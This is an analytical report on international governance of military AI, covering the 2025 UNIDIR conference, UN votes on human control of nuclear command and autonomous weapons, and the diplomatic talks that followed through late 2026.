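On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Guangyu Qiao-Franco of Radboud University, who spoke on the same panel as Kori, credited this partly to track-2 dialogue (unofficial talks between experts from different countries). She argued that assuming rivalry makes cooperation on AI impossible can itself cause cooperation to fail.

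The evidence for crediting informal dialogue is thin. Afina and Mannsperger say the commitment emerged "at least in part" from such dialogue, citing a news story about the statement and an article about talks between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They mention no draft or official's account that connects such talks to the presidents' statement.

The United States had already made a similar promise in a 2022 working paper with Britain and France, quoted by Kimball, so American officials did not need the dialogue to reach that position. China's agreement was new, and the experts may have helped bring it about, but so may a meeting between officials of the two governments in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Showing that the track-2 talks made the difference would require evidence from the Chinese side.

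Xiao Qian of Tsinghua described a smaller, more plausible benefit. Experts in the US–China talks kept misunderstanding each other because Chinese uses one term for both "AI safety" and "AI security", and the delegations understood "automatic" and "autonomous" differently. Negotiators who know this in advance are less likely to sign a text that the two sides interpret differently.

The 2024 statement appeared in each government's account of the meeting and set up no means of checking compliance. It was narrower than the 2022 promise, which covered "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 wording would in principle allow AI to select and interpret everything a president sees, as long as the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

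### Votes on AI in nuclear command

On 1 December 2025, eight months after the conference, the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

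None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour:

| Vote | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|
| Against | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Abstained | China, India, Pakistan |

Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic cast the other three votes against. Three nuclear-armed states abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

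France, Britain and the United States had promised human control in 2022, so a vote against the resolution was not necessarily a vote against human control. The resolution went further than their promise by urging nuclear-armed states to publish policies showing how they would put human control into practice. The official text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also begins by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them. States that rely on nuclear deterrence have reason to dislike that opening.

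The United States also objected more broadly to UN rules on AI. When it opposed a separate resolution on military AI, its delegation warned against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Russia and the United States both restated their commitment to human control in 2026, in reports for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kimball notes that the head of US nuclear forces told Congress in March that AI was now "integral" to his command's mission. The two positions are compatible only because human control has no agreed definition. Deen's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* quotes Vladislav Chernavskikh of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who sees broad agreement on the principle but none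 on how to define it or put it into practice. Kimball proposes that human control should mean having no physical connection between AI that helps detect an attack and the systems that authorise a launch.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons repeated the call for human control at their first review conference. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026).

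## What did speakers want from military AI governance, and what followed?

António Guterres wrote in his message to the conference that humans "must always retain control over decision-making functions" (UNIDIR, 2025). He said that recent conflicts had become testing grounds for AI that violated humanitarian law and harmed civilians. Much of the governance debate in Geneva was about what this control would involve and who should write the rules for it.

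### Human control

On the second day, Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR said she saw "no specific and precise obligation" for human involvement in the treaties or customary rules on armed conflict. Her view is compatible with Guterres's, since she was describing existing law and he was describing what ought to happen. The rules that protect civilians, for example, do not explicitly require a person to apply them. Many states believe that nobody can comply with such rules without some human supervision, so they infer a duty of human involvement from them.

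Afina and Mannsperger also record the opposite argument, that people can be a liability because they commit many of the violations. This would justify removing people only if a machine made fewer unlawful mistakes at the same task, and the argument includes no such comparison. In either case, states and individuals remain legally responsible for buying, deploying and using the system.

Jovana Davidovic of PRIO argued for preserving "appropriate human intention", which need not mean "having a human as the final presser of the button". A commander who tells a weapon what to attack, where and for how long has already formed an intention, and the weapon may carry it out accurately. But circumstances can change after launch. If a bus full of civilians stops beside the target, the commander's intention did not take it into account, and it becomes important that someone can still call off the attack.

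Davidovic wanted any rule on human involvement to specify why humans should be involved, how and at what stage. For example, a program might search drone footage and intercepted calls and propose a building as a military target. This is target development, a stage in the targeting cycle, which runs from a commander's aims to the assessment of damage after a strike. In the next stage, validation, staff check the proposal.

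- **Why?** If the purpose is safety, the person checking must be able to catch errors, which takes time and access to the original intelligence. If the purpose is to establish responsibility, a named officer with the authority to refuse may be enough, even one who catches few errors. Respect for human dignity would require someone to deliberate about the people who might die.
- **What kind?** Validation calls for judgement about whether the building really serves a military purpose. A stop button would be of little use because nothing is moving yet. It becomes useful during the attack.
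- **At what stage?** One check at validation may not be enough, since a family could move into the building before the strike.

An army could claim to meet a general demand for "human control" by having someone approve a long list of buildings in a few minutes. A usable rule might therefore require an officer who has seen the intelligence to confirm the target at validation and again shortly before the attack.

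Davidovic also saw politics in how recent policy documents have moved from "meaningful human control" towards "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The newer phrase may describe some operations better, but states that want to keep their freedom of action can also accept it more easily. Paolo Benanti of the Pontifical Gregorian University argued that the ethical debate has to come before a technology is deployed, because deployment redistributes power and risk.

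During her talk, Davidovic polled the audience on a scenario in which AI-enabled targeting had harmed civilians. Participants thought more than one actor would most likely be responsible. Afina and Mannsperger do not report percentages or the number of voters, so the poll shows only the general view of an interested audience. That view is plausible, because a developer may have overstated what the system could do and a ministry may have tested it badly before any commander used it. However, shared responsibility can lead each actor to blame the others unless the rules assign each a specific duty.

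### Existing law and new law

States broadly accept that existing international law applies to military AI but disagree about whether it is enough. UNIDIR's regional consultations on autonomous weapons found that some states were satisfied with current humanitarian law, while others wanted more, such as a ban on some or all of these weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a treaty, and Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office referred to his call for a binding ban on weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law.

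The UN debate on autonomous weapons began with human rights. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, published a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" that raised many of the concerns states still discuss. Two of Hicks's colleagues, Tim Engelhardt and Isabel Ebert, explained that human rights law applies in peacetime as well as in war, so it covers the years in which engineers collect data and build a system. It also requires states to respect people's rights, protect them from abuse by others, and create conditions in which they can exercise those rights.

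Armed forces should care about privacy because data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, can sell sensitive information about soldiers. Many states regard such sales as a threat to national security, and stronger privacy rules would help protect soldiers too.

Companies have responsibilities of their own under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. A firm should identify harm its products might cause, act to prevent or reduce that harm, and make sure victims can get a remedy. Its responsibility may continue after the sale, since suppliers often keep some influence over how a digital product works. Afina and Mannsperger list steps such as limiting data collection to what the purpose requires and preparing procedures for leaks.

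The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, so a company can disregard them without breaking international law. Governments can make such duties binding by writing them into purchase contracts. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, mention human rights requirements in public procurement as one way for states to regulate companies. Each of the three works for a campaign group, either ARTICLE 19 or Privacy International.

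Klaudia Klonowska gave the first public presentation of a manual on the international law of AI in warfare, which the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, is preparing. The manual will collect interpretations of existing law, including human rights law, criminal law and the rules on when a state may use force, for every stage of an AI system's life. It is an academic project and cannot bind states, but it could help military lawyers apply existing law before governments agree on new rules.

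### REAIM or the UN?

Song Si-jin, the South Korean ambassador, defended REAIM as an incubator for ideas and "gradual norm development". South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024. Companies, academics and civil society take part in the summits, and the closing texts do not need every government's agreement.

Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy of Russia objected that REAIM is not universal. He argued that states that had no part in writing a text have every reason to contest it later and may reopen questions that others thought settled. He wanted all states included regardless of political differences. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), REAIM's organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

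Kozyulin has a point about lasting agreement, since rules that Russia rejects will not restrain one of the world's largest armed forces. But Russia's later conduct suggests that exclusion is not its only objection. It voted against a UN discussion open to every state, then opposed any binding measure when it took part.

Izumi Nakamitsu argued that the UN is the only place where all states can discuss military AI openly and on equal terms. She wanted countries without advanced AI to take part, and mentioned open-ended working groups, which any member state can join, as one possible model. Her office would probably support such a group. But universal membership also gives opponents of rules a seat and, where decisions need consensus, a veto.

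The Global Commission works outside negotiations between states. Its 17 commissioners and 31 expert advisers come from different regions and serve in a personal capacity. Besides nuclear risks, the Commission studied the technology, human responsibility and the law. Its members wanted to classify each use of AI by where it takes place, whether there is a war, and what kind of activity it supports. An image-recognition program that helps a supply unit in peacetime would fall into a different category from one that selects targets in a city under attack.

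The commission thought governments could build on existing law. It wanted them to apply every relevant branch, including environmental law, before looking for gaps. The commission can give states a draft, but only governments can make its advice binding.

### What states wanted besides a seat

Pak Shun Ng of Singapore's defence ministry complained that much of the training offered to other states covers only the risks of military AI and sometimes drifts towards calls for bans. He argued that governments cannot make their own decisions unless they also understand the benefits. He wanted training aimed at policymakers, commanders and diplomats, with technical experts explaining what they know in terms this audience can use.

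Singapore requires its own military AI to be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. It has an interest in avoiding bans on technology it plans to use, but the point about training still holds, because a minister who has heard only about dangers cannot judge whether a particular purchase is worth the risk. Ng also cited a February 2025 statement in which Southeast Asian defence ministers agreed to exchange information on AI.

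Omran Sharaf of the United Arab Emirates preferred developing technology with partners to buying it. When his country built its first remote-sensing satellites with South Korean partners, each side shared technology it already owned, and together they created more. Sharaf argued that joint development builds habits of accountability that a buyer cannot add later. The Emirates also works with rival powers at the same time, as long as doing so preserves its sovereignty, the credibility of its institutions and the trust of its partners. Few countries have the money or engineers to negotiate on these terms.

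Baudouin Ngah Akoh of the UN Development Programme wanted African governments to have the expertise to shape the rules on military AI, not just attend meetings that others lead. These governments reportedly already use drones, surveillance and predictive software against armed groups, but they have few institutions that can assess these tools. Akoh recommended that outside bodies work through the African Union and regional organisations. Moses Khanyile of Stellenbosch University emphasised the need for data centres and other infrastructure that Africa's technical talent could use.

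Small states usually buy military AI rather than develop it, and Jason Dass, from the attorney general's office of Trinidad and Tobago, said they depend heavily on decisions made by suppliers and governments elsewhere. He also asked whether a court can accept evidence from facial recognition or an AI surveillance system, a question that military rules do not answer. Judges will have to decide this as police forces adopt technology first built for armies. Dass wanted political leaders involved from the start, because a framework without their support may never take effect. He saw regional cooperation on criminal justice as a model for countries with few specialists.

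Buyers also face secrecy. Francisco Rodríguez of the research institute FLACSO Ecuador said that confidentiality clauses in Latin American contracts prevent independent researchers from learning what a system does. A small state therefore has the most influence before it signs, when it can still insist on seeing test results, and several states negotiating together would have more influence than one alone.

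### After March 2025

| Date | Event | Where it began |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2025 | Secretary-General's report on military AI, A/80/78 | Resolution 79/239, December 2024 |
| 24 September 2025 | Announcement of the Global Commission's report, *Responsible by Design* | REAIM summit, 2023 |
| 1 December 2025 | General Assembly resolution 80/58 | Follow-up to resolution 79/239 |
| 4–5 February 2026 | Third REAIM summit, A Coruña, Spain | Summit series since 2023 |
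| 15–17 June 2026 | Informal exchanges among states, Geneva | Resolution 80/58 |
| 18–19 June 2026 | Second UNIDIR conference, Geneva | The 2025 conference |

Only the second conference grew directly out of the first. The General Assembly had asked for Guterres's report three months before the first conference. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that it was the first report on military AI by a UN Secretary-General. Work on the Global Commission's report was well advanced by March 2025, since the report took 18 months, according to HCSS, the Dutch think tank that runs the commission's secretariat.

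The conference may still have influenced what people wrote. UNIDIR (2026) describes it as "a channel for substantive input" into governance initiatives but does not name a text that changed as a result. Showing an effect would require finding arguments from the conference in later submissions and ruling out other sources for them.

The conference is more likely to have influenced the voluntary framework for companies that UNIDIR is now developing with the UN human rights office, which addresses the responsibilities that Ebert and Engelhardt described. However, UNIDIR presents the framework as part of its wider work on AI, and its staff were already working with companies through RAISE before the conference.

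### The vote and the informal exchanges

The Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, the United Nations reported. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution, the Arms Control Association notes. Its position more likely changed because Donald Trump had since replaced Joe Biden as president than because of anything said in Geneva.

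On the same day, the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. China abstained after supporting the broader text on military AI. This fits Just Security's assessment that China publicly favours a binding treaty on autonomous weapons but will be careful about limits on its own forces.

Resolution 80/58 led to three days of informal exchanges at the UN in Geneva, which the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered measures including a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, information exchanges, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. They did not agree on any, although most thought further talks would be useful.

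Just Security gives a more hopeful account, in which most states wanted a new UN process and many favoured an open-ended working group. Both accounts may be accurate, since it is easier to agree to hold talks than to agree on their result. Russia said it could accept a dialogue if it worked by consensus and involved all the major powers. With the United States refusing to attend, that condition could prevent the talks from starting. Russia also proposed using the UN Disarmament Commission, which could not meet formally in 2026 because the United States objected to discussing emerging technologies there.

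Delegates at the exchanges spent little time on the points the human rights officials had raised in March 2025. Joris and colleagues complain that delegates concentrated on humanitarian law, treated data as a technical matter and barely discussed companies. Delegates spent only one hour on existing and proposed rules, during which Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR urged states to build on what they had already agreed about civilian AI.

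### The second conference and the autumn of 2026

UNIDIR held its second conference immediately after the exchanges. *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026), which contains the agenda, shows more involvement from the arms and investment industries. Employees of the defence companies Helsing and Kongsberg discussed responsibility on a panel with representatives of Microsoft and the UN human rights office, and another panel dealt with investors. Palantir gave a demonstration. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, took part in a 40-minute conversation.

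Some of the concerns from 2025 also had their own talks, including ones on Kenya's national strategy and the risks to small island states. The last 100 minutes were for discussing next steps, with diplomats from Russia, Brazil, Egypt, France, South Korea and China. No US official appears on the agenda.

On 17 June UNIDIR had also opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. Its director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, had funded it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). American officials therefore seem more willing to pay for research at the UN than to discuss rules there. In October Geiss announced a new forum on military AI within the centre but was vague about what the forum would do.

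The General Assembly had to decide whether to set up a working group at its session in autumn 2026. Its disarmament committee met in October, but many governments first wanted to know the future of the separate talks on autonomous weapons, which another conference would decide in November. By the end of October, 163 states had backed a further resolution on those weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That vote did not decide whether the UN should have a permanent forum for other military uses of AI.

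The November conference ended on the 21st with an agreement to continue the autonomous weapons talks for two more years. Russian opposition weakened the text, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States that worry about overlapping negotiations now have a reason to delay a wider process until 2028. REAIM will continue in the meantime, and Kenya plans to host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027.
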